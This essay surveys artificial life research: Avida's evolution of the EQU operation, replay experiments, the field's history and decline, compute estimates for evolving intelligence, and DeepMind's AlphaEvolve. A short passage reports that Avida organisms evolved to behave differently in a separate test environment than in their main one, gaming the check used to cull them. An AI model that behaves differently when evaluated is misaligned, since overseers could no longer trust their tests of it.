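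The first big difference from Tierra is that Avida gives each organism its own memory and virtual processor, and by default no other organism can read or write that memory. In Core World, an earlier system by Steen Rasmussen, programs kept copying code into each other until none could reproduce properly. Tierra prevented this but still let programs run each other's code, as its parasites did. In Avida, such parasites can't evolve unless the experimenter allows it. Separating the organisms removes some of what made Tierra interesting, but it also means an organism's abilities come from its own code, so a researcher can study it in isolation.

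The other difference, which developed from Adami's bonus, is that each organism has a "merit" that sets the speed of its processor relative to the others. An organism with twice the merit of another executes twice as many instructions in the same time. The experimenter lists the computations that raise merit, and Avida checks only whether the output is correct, not how the program produced it.

This puts Avida somewhere between Ray's approach and Sims's. Its organisms have to copy themselves rather than being selected directly by a score, but a person decides which abilities will help them copy themselves faster.

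### One organism's life

An Avida genome is a loop of instructions, and the standard instruction set has 26. Any sequence is a legal program, though most do nothing useful. The processor has three 32-bit registers, two stacks for storing more numbers, and four pointers called heads. One head marks the current instruction, two mark where to read and write during copying, and the last helps with jumps.

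The processor starts at the first instruction. The organism's memory is only as long as its genome, so the program must first request more space for its offspring. It then places the read head at the start of the genome and the write head at the start of the new space. The "copy" instruction copies one instruction and moves both heads forward, and the program repeats this until it reaches the end of the genome. Occasionally the copy instruction writes a random instruction in place of the right one.

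During the same life, the program may also read numbers, combine them and output a result. If the result matches a computation on the experimenter's list, Avida records the reward.

Finally, a "divide" instruction splits off the copy. Avida ignores this instruction if, for example, the program has filled less than half of the offspring's memory. If the division succeeds, Avida may randomly insert or delete an instruction in the offspring. It then puts the offspring in a nearby cell of the organisms' grid, and any organism already there dies. The parent's processor resets to its state at birth and starts again.

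Rewards take effect only at division, when parent and offspring both get the new speed. If rewards took effect immediately, mutants that performed computations but never divided could use up nearly all the processor time, and reproduction would stop.

### Nine operations and fifty populations

The biologist Richard Lenski and the philosopher Robert Pennock, with Ofria and Adami, published the best-known Avida experiment in 2003 in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*. They asked how a complex ability could evolve when it needs many parts that seem useless separately. Darwin had worried about the same problem in the case of the eye.

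The ancestor program had 50 instructions. Fifteen of these copied the program, and the other 35 were filler. It could not perform any logic operations, but its descendants would run faster if they evolved any of nine such operations. Each operation takes two 32-bit strings, or one for NOT, and produces a new string bit by bit. Only one of the 26 available instructions, *nand*, performs logic, so programs have to build the other operations from it.

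| Operation | Output bit is 1 when | Fewest *nand* steps | Speed multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | the input is 0 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND | the inputs are not both 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | both inputs are 1 | 2 | 4 |
| OR_N | the first is 1 or the second is 0 | 2 | 4 |
| OR | at least one input is 1 | 3 | 8 |
| AND_N | the first is 1 and the second is 0 | 3 | 8 |
| NOR | both inputs are 0 | 4 | 16 |
| XOR | the inputs differ | 4 | 16 |
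| EQU | the inputs are the same | 5 | 32 |

The rewards multiply, and each operation counts once per lifetime. An organism that performs all nine gets about 33.6 million (2²⁵) times as much processor time as one of the same length that performs none.

EQU ("equals") is the hardest. With the short inputs 1100 and 1010, it should return 1001, because the inputs agree in the first and last positions. Five *nand* steps are enough:

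1. 1100 and 1010 give 0111.
2. 1100 and 0111 give 1011.
3. 1010 and 0111 give 1101.
4. 1011 and 1101 give 0110.
5. 0110 and 0110 give 1001.

The result of step 1 is NAND and the result of step 4 is XOR, so a program that performs EQU this way contains two other rewarded operations. It also needs instructions to read the inputs, store the intermediate results and output the answer. The shortest program that Lenski and colleagues could write by hand had 19 instructions and could not copy itself. A random string of 19 instructions has about one chance in 10²⁷ of matching it.

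Each population started with 3,600 copies of the ancestor and ran for about 16,000 of the ancestor's generations. The team rewarded all nine operations in 50 populations and only EQU in 50 control populations. They then tried 36 more sets of rewards, each leaving out one or two of the simpler operations, with ten populations per set.

| Operations rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
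|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 |
| Only EQU | 50 | 0 |

The control populations failed even though they produced more distinct genomes, an average of 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million when all nine operations earned rewards. They produced more because their programs stayed shorter and reproduced faster. But a program halfway to EQU had no advantage over one that had made no progress.

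At least one population evolved EQU under each of the 36 other sets of rewards, so no single simpler operation or pair of them was essential. EQU's evolution required some useful intermediate abilities, but various combinations of them were sufficient.

Lenski and colleagues expected the objection that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing an ability that could be built from other useful abilities. They replied that evolutionary theory requires this. That is a good answer for biology, but the objection matters more for anyone who hopes to evolve intelligence. The researchers could choose which intermediate steps to reward because they already knew how to build EQU from *nand*. Nobody has a similar list of steps for reasoning or language. The 36 further sets of rewards suggest that such a list could have gaps, but EQU never evolved in the control, where no simpler ability was rewarded.

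### A harmful step that led to EQU

The team followed one of the 23 successful populations in detail. They took the most common genome at the end of the run and traced its ancestors back to the original program. This line had 344 steps at which an offspring differed from its parent, and EQU first appeared at step 111.

| Steps | Beneficial | Neutral | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 111 | 45 | 48 | 18 |
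| 112 to 344 | 62 | 132 | 39 |

Many harmful mutations survived in the line that won, but most of the early ones reduced fitness by less than 3 per cent. Avida's organisms in this experiment reproduced asexually, copying their genomes whole, so a slightly harmful mutation could spread if a useful one soon appeared in the same genome.

Two of the early mutations, however, cut fitness by more than half. One of them, at step 110, destroyed the ability to perform NAND. Only two organisms ever had the resulting genome, and one of them produced the first offspring that could perform EQU.

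The team tested whether EQU depended on the harmful mutation from step 110 or had just happened to appear in a program that carried it. They reversed the mutation in the first program that performed EQU, and the program could no longer perform it. The harmful mutation was therefore necessary for EQU, at least in that genome.

The pair of mutations was beneficial because the reward for EQU outweighed the loss of NAND and AND. Suppose the organism's speed was 1 before step 110. Losing NAND reduced it to 0.5. The next mutation added EQU, which multiplied the speed by 32, but also destroyed AND, which divided it by 4. The final speed was therefore 0.5 × 32 / 4 = 4, ignoring any change in how efficiently the program copied itself. This is an example of *epistasis*, in which the effect of a mutation depends on the rest of the genome.

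In five of the 23 successful populations, the mutation just before EQU was harmful. In three of these, reversing it removed EQU.

Barton and Zuidema (2003), in *Evolution*, found this less surprising than it looks. If a harmful first mutation occurs at rate *μ*₁ and reduces fitness by a fraction *s*, it lasts for about 1/*s* generations, during which the second mutation can occur at rate *μ*₂. Such pairs should therefore become established at a rate of about *μ*₁*μ*₂/*s*, compared with about *μ*₁ for a single useful mutation.

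In the experiment, the chance of one particular substitution at one position is 0.0025 / 25, or 0.0001 per copy. Among 3,600 organisms, that mutation appears about once every three generations. If the mutation halves fitness, a particular second mutation should follow it about once every 14,000 generations, or roughly once per run.

Avida's high mutation rate makes the pair much more likely. If both rates were a thousand times lower, the pair would be a million times rarer in a population of the same size. Barton and Zuidema concluded that such pairs would be unlikely in most real organisms, though they gave some biological examples, including paired changes in RNA molecules.

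Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013) later tested whether harmful mutations matter more generally in *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones*. They compared ordinary Avida populations with others in which they did not allow harmful mutations. The ordinary populations reached higher fitness, because some harmful mutations made further improvements possible. But Covert wrote on his blog that it is impossible to predict which harmful mutations will do this.

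### Taking an evolved program apart

To learn how the first EQU program worked, Lenski and colleagues replaced each of its 60 instructions in turn with one that does nothing and tested which abilities remained. EQU disappeared in 35 cases, so it depended on at least 35 instructions. Twenty-two of these were also necessary for simpler operations. Evolution had added 27 of the 35 since the ancestor, and 26 of those were in place before any program in the line performed EQU.

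This is a much more complete account than Thompson and Layzell could give of their circuit, but removing one instruction at a time can still mislead. In another population, EQU seemed to need only 17 instructions, fewer than in the shortest hand-written program. But the evolved program was partly redundant. When the researchers removed one instruction, other code could make up for it, so the test missed some of the instructions involved.

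Even with all this knowledge, no one could have predicted the path in advance. The 23 successful populations began with the same ancestor and the same rewards, and differed only in their random numbers. Sixteen mutations could in principle have been enough, yet EQU took between 51 and 721 steps to appear, and each of the 23 programs performed it in a different way. A researcher who had seen these results could predict that about half of a new batch of populations would evolve EQU, but not which ones or how.

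### Rerunning history

A record of ancestors shows which steps happened, but not how likely the outcome was at each step. Researchers can estimate that with a *replay experiment*, in which they restart evolution many times from a saved point, with different random numbers, and count how often the same ability evolves. If it evolves in 5 per cent of the replays from one generation and 60 per cent of those from the next, a change between the two generations made the ability much more likely to evolve.

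Ferguson and Lalejini (2026), in *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, describe an earlier Avida study of this kind by Ferguson and others. It examined the evolution of associative learning, in which an organism learns during its life that one thing goes with another. One harmful mutation raised the chance that associative learning would evolve by 64 percentage points. It occurred 26 steps before the mutation that produced the ability, so a researcher who looked only at the last few steps would have missed it.

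Their own demonstration used a different system, in which programs evolved to classify numbers as small, large or neither. Only three of 1,000 populations produced a perfect solution. In one of them, the chance of success rose from 1 to 40 per cent in a single generation, although the best score in the population stayed the same and the main line of descent had no mutation at that point. The cause must have been elsewhere in the population or in which programs reproduced, so a complete list of one program's ancestors can leave out the decisive event.

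### The cost of a full explanation

Testing the 60 single replacements in Lenski's program takes very little computing. When mutations interact, as they did at steps 110 and 111, combinations need testing too, and their number grows quickly. A genome of 100 instructions, with 25 possible substitutions at each position, has 2,500 single mutants and about 3.1 million double mutants. Researchers have tested all the single and double mutants of individual Avida genomes. Adding triple mutants would bring the total to about 2.5 billion.

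Replays also require many runs. Ferguson and Lalejini ran 100 replays from every generation of their three successful populations, about 36,700 runs in total. They suggest starting with a few widely spaced generations and adding more where the chance of success changes sharply, though this can miss brief changes. To save storage, a researcher can first run everything without detailed records, then repeat the interesting runs with the same random numbers and save more data. Ferguson and Lalejini consider replays impractical when a single run already needs a lot of computing.

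Avida and similar platforms usually record ancestry directly as the simulation runs, but this becomes difficult with very large populations. *A Scalable Trie Building Algorithm for High-Throughput Phyloanalysis* (2025) deals with building family trees for experiments run on chips the size of a whole silicon wafer. Better algorithms can reduce the computation needed to build these trees, but researchers still have to work out what the changes along the branches did.

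So the method would scale to somewhat larger programs, especially if researchers ask narrow questions, but probably not to anything that takes a lot of computation to run even once. Replays can also explain an ability only after it has evolved, and using them to steer a run would take longer than letting the run finish.

Another advantage of testing organisms after a run is that the results can't affect how they evolve. Lehman and colleagues report that Ofria once used a separate test environment during a run to decide which mutants to remove. The organisms evolved to behave differently there than in the main environment, and he needed several attempts to correct the problem.

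### Avida in recent research

Researchers have used Avida mostly to study biology. They found early on that at high mutation rates, organisms that copy themselves slowly but tolerate mutations well can outcompete faster, more fragile ones. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* notes that researchers later extended these experiments to real viruses.

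In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) switched populations back and forth between two environments that rewarded different logic operations. After about 30,000 generations, they took the most common genome from each population and generated every mutant one or two mutations away from it. When the environment had switched about every 30 generations, a median of some 45,800 of these mutants were perfectly adapted to the other environment. In populations kept in just one of the environments, the median was one mutant. When the mutation rate could also evolve, it rose, which helped populations adapt to environments they had not encountered before.

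There is little evidence of new Avida experiments since the start of 2025. Ferguson and Lalejini drew on earlier Avida studies in their guide to replays but did not use Avida for their demonstration. A group at Spain's national research council (CSIC) has extended the software to study both hosts evolving alongside parasites and organisms that benefit one another, according to CSIC's *Avida* page.

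## How artificial life separated from AI and why it stayed small

Researchers were evolving programs within AI more than twenty years before the first artificial life workshop. In the early 1960s, the engineer Lawrence Fogel began evolving *finite-state machines*, simple devices that read a symbol, output a symbol and move from one internal state to another. He thought intelligence depended on predicting one's surroundings, so he gave each machine a sequence of symbols and scored it on how well it predicted the next one. He then changed the machines at random, for example by adding a state or redirecting a transition, and kept the better ones. Fogel, Alvin Owens and Michael Walsh described the method in *Artificial Intelligence through Simulated Evolution* (1966).

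In one of their tests, the sequence showed whether each successive whole number was prime. The score included a small penalty for every state, and the run ended with a one-state machine that always predicted "not prime". Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, so that prediction was right about four times in five.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, had already explained why he expected little from such methods. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), he discussed Richard Friedberg's attempt at IBM to make a machine learn short programs through random changes. The machine took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky blamed what he called the mesa phenomenon, in which most small changes to a program don't affect its score and a few change it greatly. In the toy problem of counting ones, every correct bit raises the score. If only 11111111 scored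 anything, selection could not favor any string over another until chance produced that one.

Later experiments supported Minsky's diagnosis but showed that the problem he identified could be overcome. In Avida, the EQU operation evolved only when simpler operations were also rewarded. Ray had to invent a new machine language before random changes to his programs were useful.

John Holland, at the University of Michigan, treated evolution as a general theory of adaptation. His *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (1975) stressed recombination, which can combine partial solutions from different parents. This helps only if partial solutions score well on their own, so it did not fully answer Minsky's objection. Most AI researchers paid little attention to either Fogel or Holland, and by 1985 researchers working on Holland's methods had their own conference.

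### Five days at Los Alamos

AI was a much larger field, with conferences that drew thousands of people, but 1987 was a bad year for it. Companies had spent heavily on *expert systems*, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, and many found them expensive to maintain. The market for the specialised computers that ran much of this software collapsed that year. Interest in neural networks was growing again, though, after a training method drew attention to them in 1986.

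Langton had been urging colleagues for years to hold a conference on artificial life, and eventually organised one himself. The Center for Nonlinear Studies at Los Alamos, the Santa Fe Institute and Apple Computer sponsored it. In September 1987 about 160 computer scientists, biologists, physicists, anthropologists and others met for five days, with some thirty talks and twenty demonstrations.

Craig Reynolds showed a film of simulated birds, called "boids", that flew as a flock although each followed only a few rules, such as keeping close to its neighbours without hitting them. In one unscripted moment, a boid bumped into a pillar, fluttered briefly and then hurried after the others. Peter Broadwell had a simulated fishbowl in which fish ate one another, grew and bred. While he was away, some computer artists changed its settings and left it running overnight. In the morning he found sixty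 tiny fish of a single species swimming in circles like a school.

Langton reported that the audience spontaneously applauded many of the bottom-up models, but few if any of those with rules for the behaviour of the whole. He suggested, half-jokingly, that if artificial life had an equivalent of the Turing test, it was "I'll recognize life when I see it". Like Turing's test, this has the weakness of depending on what impresses a human observer.

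Langton also thought the workshop had taught the participants to take environments more seriously. Most of their models had simple environments that responded in fixed ways, so evolution in them was predictable. He concluded that what counts as fit should emerge from the system. Tierra was an attempt at this, and Ray presented it at the next workshop.

### An institute, a journal and a forecast

The field grew quickly at first. Yaeger (1990), in *Artificial Life II Conference Report*, reported that about 340 scientists and quite a number of journalists attended the second workshop, in Santa Fe in February 1990, whereas few journalists had attended the first. A European conference followed in 1991, and MIT Press launched the journal *Artificial Life* with an issue dated autumn 1993 and winter 1994.

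The Santa Fe Institute gave the American researchers a base. A group of scientists, many of them from Los Alamos, had founded it in 1984 to study complex systems across disciplines. Artificial life therefore developed close to physics and theoretical biology, while AI remained mainly in computer science departments and companies. The separation was never complete, since Brooks worked in MIT's AI laboratory and Minsky lectured at the fifth artificial life conference, in Nara, Japan. But Hayles reports that Brooks and his colleagues thought AI had exhausted its potential and that artificial life would replace it.

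In *Artificial Life: The Coming Evolution*, the physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin (1990) forecast that a new class of organisms would probably emerge within fifty to a hundred years. They expected people to design the first of these organisms, which would then reproduce and evolve into something else. They thought their emergence would be the most significant event since the appearance of human beings, and could have a larger impact than the industrial revolution or nuclear weapons. The essay also appeared in *Artificial Life II*, the proceedings of the second workshop (Langton, Taylor and colleagues, 1992).

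The forecast rested on a broad idea of life. Farmer and Belin listed eight properties, including self-reproduction, a metabolism and a stored self-description, and treated life as a matter of degree. Computer viruses already had most of the eight, but they largely lacked stability under small changes and the ability to evolve, since they changed mainly when programmers rewrote them.

Farmer and Belin also argued that artificial organisms would evolve quickly, because they would partly control their own reproduction and could redesign their offspring without waiting for a lucky mutation. They expected economic incentives to produce such organisms whether or not anyone studied them as a science. One of their examples was a NASA study of mining machines that would copy themselves on the Moon, starting from 100 tonnes of equipment.

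The main forecast was for 2040 to 2090, fifty to a hundred years after 1990, so it is too early to judge. But they also predicted that computing power would grow about a thousandfold every twenty years and roughly match the human brain by 2025. The fastest supercomputers improved more quickly than that. The top machine on the first list of the world's fastest supercomputers, in 1993, performed about 60 billion operations a second. The top machine in late 2024 performed about 1.7 quintillion, some 29 million times as many. The predicted rate would have given an increase of about 50,000 times.

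Farmer and Belin considered software the harder problem and did not predict when it would be solved. They wanted programs that could learn from experience, write other programs and pursue goals in poorly specified surroundings. Language models can now do these things to a considerable extent, but they learned to program mainly from code that people had written.

### The claim that programs can be alive

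Many people in the field hoped to model life. Langton also made what became known as the *strong claim*, that a program with the right organisation would be alive in the same sense as a bacterium. He assumed that an organism's "logical form" is separable from its material, and that being alive is a property of the form.

Hayles noted the obvious objection that Langton had defined life so that programs would qualify and then claimed that they did. But she thought the claim persuaded people because it fitted older habits of thought. Western philosophy has often ranked form above matter, and physicists have long looked for simple rules behind complicated phenomena.

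The strong claim also helped researchers justify their work. According to Hayles, other scientists often asked what good artificial life was, and researchers in the field joked that it was a solution in search of a problem. A biologist could dismiss any simulation result as a product of the program unless the same mechanism operated in nature. If the programs were alive, they were worth studying for themselves and no longer had to represent anything else.

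Langton compared artificial organisms to synthetic chemicals. Early chemists could study only substances found in nature. Once chemists could make new ones, they could design compounds to test particular ideas, and chemistry advanced much faster. He hoped that artificial organisms would do the same for biology.

The comparison is limited because a synthetic chemical obeys the same physical laws as a natural one, while a digital organism obeys rules that somebody chose. For example, Ray borrowed addressing by template from biology, so a similarity between Tierra and nature might only reflect what he put in. Calling the programs alive doesn't remove this difficulty. An experiment in Tierra can suggest that parasites promote diversity in forests, but a biologist would still have to study a forest to find out whether they do.

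Hayles identified another reason for other scientists to hesitate about artificial life. They usually test a theory by its predictions, but artificial life researchers emphasised emergence, which often meant results nobody had predicted. Such results can be interesting, but it isn't obvious what theory they confirm.

### Bar graphs and a story of struggle

Stefan Helmreich, an anthropologist whose work Hayles draws on, spent several months at the Santa Fe Institute and interviewed Langton, Ray, Holland and others. Many of the people he spoke to used "world" or "universe" for any closed system whose simple low-level laws support more complicated behaviour. Several thought the real world was fundamentally mathematical, and others thought it consisted of information. Someone who believes either of these things would see less difference between a program in a simulated world and an animal in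 the real one than most people do.

Helmreich argued in his later book *Silicon Second Nature* (1998) that researchers had built their own culture into their artificial worlds, including ideas about family, competition and creation. A visitor to the 1987 workshop was surprised by how often participants mentioned God.

Hayles concentrated on how people described Tierra. Tierra displayed bar graphs showing how many programs of each length were in memory over time. People then examined the code of those programs, worked out what had changed, and told the result as a story of races rising and falling as they struggled to leave descendants.

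A Santa Fe Institute publicity video took this further, showing Tierra's programs as ant-like creatures built from solid blocks, living in a landscape inside the computer. Lightning represented the force that brought them to life, and a skull represented the reaper. Hayles objected that the programs had no bodies apart from their code, so the pictures encouraged viewers to see purposeful behaviour where a computer was executing instructions.

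The researchers had reasonable replies to some of this criticism. An artist made the video for a general audience, and Hayles acknowledged that Ray and his colleagues knew it had no scientific standing. Ray had written that a digital organism's "body" is the pattern of information in memory. Not everyone at the institute accepted the strong claim. One researcher told an interviewer that life was "in the eye of the beholder", meaning that it depended on the observer and not the system.

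Hayles also conceded that Ray's biological language was more than decoration. Ray had designed Tierra to produce something like an ecosystem, so words such as "parasite" expressed what he was trying to build. These words can also be accurate, as his experiments with hosts and parasites showed, but words like "struggle" suggest effort that has no counterpart in the code. Showing events in a bar graph doesn't make them less real, since epidemiologists also study diseases through counts. The criticism still weakens the strong claim, because part of the impression of life came from the names and pictures.

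### Stagnation, few uses and no human data

Artificial life probably stayed small because its systems stopped producing anything more complex, not because of its bad metaphors. Farmer and Belin saw in 1990 that the sturdiest self-copying patterns of the time had not evolved beyond a fairly simple level, and they thought that getting them to do so was probably the central problem in the field. Tierra went further than its predecessors but also levelled off.

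Because evolving programs reached a plateau, nobody had a reason to pay for larger experiments. In the 2010s, AI researchers found that neural networks usually improved when they were larger and trained on more data, and each success attracted money for a bigger attempt. Artificial life might have attracted investment in the same way if its programs had kept getting more capable as computers got faster, but faster computers mostly made them reach the plateau sooner.

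The field also had few applications of its own, partly because other fields took up its useful ideas. Film studios adopted methods based on Reynolds's boids, engineers used evolutionary algorithms to design parts, and people bought the Roomba as a vacuum cleaner, not as artificial life. The number of people who call themselves artificial life researchers therefore understates the field's influence. By the early 2000s, though, even sympathetic readers were disappointed. *The death of artificial life*, a blog post from about ten years after Steven Levy's popular 1992 book on the subject, described the results as decidedly mixed and the more ambitious ideas as having retreated into philosophy.

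Learning from human data later gave AI an enormous advantage over artificial life. A neural network trained on textbooks and working programs doesn't have to rediscover what people worked out to write them, while a population evolving from simple copiers has no comparable help. This helps to explain why the gap between the fields became so wide. But it can't be the original cause, because artificial life was already small in 2002, ten years before neural networks began to win major image-recognition contests.

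### The cost of rerunning evolution

Perhaps evolution could produce intelligence in a computer, but only at a scale that nobody can afford. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, estimated what it would take to simulate the nervous systems of all the animals that evolution had to work with. They ignored the evolution of cells and metabolism, since a computer already has a supply of energy. They started from the number of neurons alive at one time:

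- about 10¹⁹ insects, with 10⁵ neurons each (as many as a fruit fly), have 10²⁴ neurons in total
- other animals might raise this tenfold, to 10²⁵

Suppose the simulation has to cover a billion years of evolution in one year. It must then run 10⁹ times faster than nature. The cost of each neuron depends on how much detail matters. A very abstract model might need about one operation per second of simulated time, while a highly detailed one might need 10¹⁰. The computer would therefore have to perform between

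10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 1 = 10³⁴ and 10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10¹⁰ = 10⁴⁴

operations per second for a year. (Shulman and Bostrom give 10³¹ as the lower figure, but the factors they list lead to 10³⁴.) The fastest computer at the time managed about 10¹⁶. If computers became ten times faster every 6.7 years, as ordinary ones recently had, it would take about 120 years to reach even the lower figure.

Researchers usually describe a training run by its total number of operations. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so a year-long run of the least demanding version of the simulation would need about 3 × 10⁴¹ operations.

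Ajeya Cotra reached a similar total in a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her calculation. She assumed that the typical ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm, that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time, and that each brain performed 10⁴ operations per second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, this gives

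10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ operations.

Cotra gave this route only 10 per cent of the weight in her overall forecast. In a 2023 revision, Ahuja and Schmidt lowered the estimate to at most 2 × 10⁴⁰, which makes little difference at this scale.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, a large language model from 2025. Cotra's total is 200 trillion times larger. Later models may have used more, but even a million chips, each doing 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, would do only 3 × 10²⁸ operations in a year. Cotra's total is still about three trillion times larger than that.

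These figures cover only the computation needed to simulate brains. Sempere objected that neurons need something to respond to, so the simulation must include an environment. He estimated that running the computer game Minecraft takes about 5 × 10¹¹ operations per second. If every million of Cotra's worms shared a world that detailed, the simulation would need 10¹⁵ worlds, which would take 50 times as much computation as the brains. Simulating a physically realistic Earth would take far more.

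Shulman and Bostrom thought an artificial environment could be much simpler than nature, and perhaps better. Much of natural selection is for traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to disease, and it often favours a brain that uses less energy over a cleverer one. An engineer could select for reasoning directly and skip mutations that are known to be fatal. They could not say whether such improvements would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). With the imaginary million chips, the company would need to save between 12 and 13 orders of magnitude, based on Cotra's figure. A saving of 10 would still leave the project hopeless, while 25 would make it easy. The estimate does show that copying nature's methods at nature's scale is impractical, but it is too uncertain to rule out evolving a mind more efficiently.

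One rerun of evolution may also not be enough to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that every intelligent species will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, however rarely this happens elsewhere. If intelligence takes extraordinary luck to evolve, a computer could repeat the whole history of animal life without producing anything more intelligent than a fish.

The amount of computation required is therefore a good explanation for why nobody has evolved a human-level mind from scratch, but not for why the early systems levelled off. Tierra's parasites and cheaters appeared within a day on computers of the early 1990s, and Sims evolved his walkers in a few hours. The field probably stayed small mainly because these systems stopped developing. That discouraged investment, and the useful offshoots and the later success of training on human data then drew people elsewhere.

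### Where present-day AI falls

Most language models start by learning from human text, so in that respect they are closer to the old AI than to artificial life. But some systems learn mainly from their own trials. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games. It came to play at a very high standard, sometimes in ways that experts found unfamiliar. This is close to the artificial life idea of intelligence that develops its own methods.

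David Silver, who led that work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of *reinforcement learning* (learning from rewards), argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI would increasingly learn this way. They thought that learning from human data could not take a system far beyond what people already know, and that the supply of good data was running out. They expected future agents to act over long periods and learn from measurable results in the world. One of their examples was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated about 100 million more through its own attempts.

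AlphaProof also shows why the old division no longer works well. It started with human proofs and later learned from its own trials. Many language models now go through similar stages, first learning from text and then practising on problems whose answers a program can check.

| System | Where its behaviour comes from | What decides success |
|---|---|---|
| Language model in its first training | Mostly human text | How well it predicts the next piece of text |
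| Language model after further practice | Human text, then its own attempts | Programs that check answers, or people's ratings |
| AlphaZero | Games against itself | The rules of the game |
| Sims's creatures | Mutation and selection | A score that Sims wrote |
| Tierra's programs | Copying errors and competition | Which programs leave copies |

AlphaZero has more in common with Sims's creatures than with Tierra, because people decided what counted as success for both AlphaZero and the creatures. Unlike either, AlphaZero improved by adjusting a neural network instead of selecting among offspring. Silver and Sutton's agents would also pursue goals that people could set and revise. Systems like Tierra, in which the only measure of success is leaving copies, have remained almost entirely within artificial life.

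### The field in 2026

Artificial life is still an active field, with a conference every year. The 27th took place in Waterloo, Canada, from 17 to 21 August 2026, alongside a conference on applied mathematics. *ALIFE 2026*, the proceedings edited by Nehaniv, Lewis and colleagues (2026), is dedicated to Inman Harvey, a pioneer in evolving robot controllers, who died that year. The 2027 conference will be in Prague.

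The *ALIFE2026 Program* (2026), the artificial life conference's tentative timetable from June, has sixteen paper sessions with room for about a hundred talks, around three times as many as in 1987. By comparison, NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, accepted more than 5,000 papers in 2025. ICORE, a widely used ranking of computer science conferences, puts the artificial life conference in category C, below A*, A and B.

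The programme still includes many of the old subjects. There is a competition for virtual creatures, a talk on how replicators arise in a soup of self-modifying programs, and another that re-examines Fogel's evolved machines for signs of hierarchical complexity. There is also a session called "What is Life?" and a separate workshop on defining life, so researchers have not settled the question behind Langton's strong claim.

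Artificial life researchers have also not solved the problem that Farmer and Belin considered central, which is how to produce novelty continually. Adams, Blanco and colleagues (2026) still list this as a goal of the field in their conference abstract, *Transformational Novelty with an Automata Meta-Chemistry*. They moved an older system called Physis onto faster graphics processors and reproduced its original results. Programs in Physis can change both their own code and the language they run in, which might give evolution more room than a fixed set of instructions does.

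The largest change is that researchers in artificial life have begun to study language models. One workshop at Waterloo treated groups of AI agents as ecologies and discussed their safety and security. Another, on "agent ethology", proposed to observe artificial agents in the wild, as biologists observe animals. The conference website, ALIFE 2026 (2026), lists a keynote in which Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia argued that language models and similar systems create new opportunities to build algorithms that keep innovating.

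## Evolution with language models: AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Most random changes to a computer program break it, which is why Ray invented a new machine language for Tierra. In the 2020s, researchers began using language models to write the changes instead. Because a language model has learned from large amounts of human code, its edits are far more likely to work than random ones. Human code therefore influences the variations, but an automatic test, not a person, selects among the edited programs.

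### How AlphaEvolve works

The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in May 2025. It works only on problems whose solutions a computer can grade. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain that the user supplies a starting program, with the parts that may change marked, and a function that runs a candidate and returns one or more scores. The starting program has to run but can be very crude. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

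1. It takes a parent program from a database, along with some other earlier programs as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt, the text that the language model will receive, from these programs, their scores and some instructions. The user can add background such as equations or research papers.
3. The language model returns edits. Each gives a passage of code to find and a passage to replace it with.
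4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits to the parent, which produces a child.
5. The scoring function runs the child, often on easy tests first so that weak candidates don't take up time on hard ones.
6. If the child looks promising, it goes into the database with its scores.

AlphaEvolve used two of Google's models. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many proposals quickly, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied occasional better ones. AlphaEvolve could succeed with a few thousand proposals, whereas DeepMind's earlier system FunSearch needed millions and evolved only 10 to 20 lines of code at a time.

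If the database kept only the highest scorers, it might soon fill with near-copies of one program. AlphaEvolve avoids this partly by using ideas from *MAP-Elites*, a method that sorts candidates into categories and keeps the best in each. If the categories are based on length, for example, a mediocre short program survives until a better short one appears, and its descendants may be useful.

The team tested how much each part contributes by removing parts one at a time. They removed evolution by giving the model the same starting program every time, and in a separate test they left the background information out of the prompts. Each change made the results clearly worse on both test problems. Replacing the two models with a single small one also made the results worse on the one problem where they tried it. So the results depended on selection over many rounds as well as on the model's knowledge.

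### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers, and multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices in the usual way takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of the usual eight, though it needs more additions. A 4 × 4 matrix is also a 2 × 2 grid of 2 × 2 blocks, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

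In methods like these, each multiplication is between a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix and a weighted sum of entries from the second. Each entry of the answer is a weighted sum of these products. With 48 multiplications and 16 entries in each of the three matrices, there are 48 × (16 + 16 + 16) = 2,304 weights to find, and together they must give the right answer for every pair of matrices.

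AlphaEvolve evolved a program to search for these weights, rather than evolving the weights directly. It started with a standard routine that adjusts random weights in small steps to reduce the error. Each version's score depended on how few multiplications it achieved and how often it reached that number from different random starts. The scoring function also rounded the weights to whole or half numbers, so that a successful method would be exact. Over 15 mutations, the program acquired random noise to help it explore, a penalty for weights far from whole or half numbers, and a limit on large weights that tightened and relaxed in cycles.

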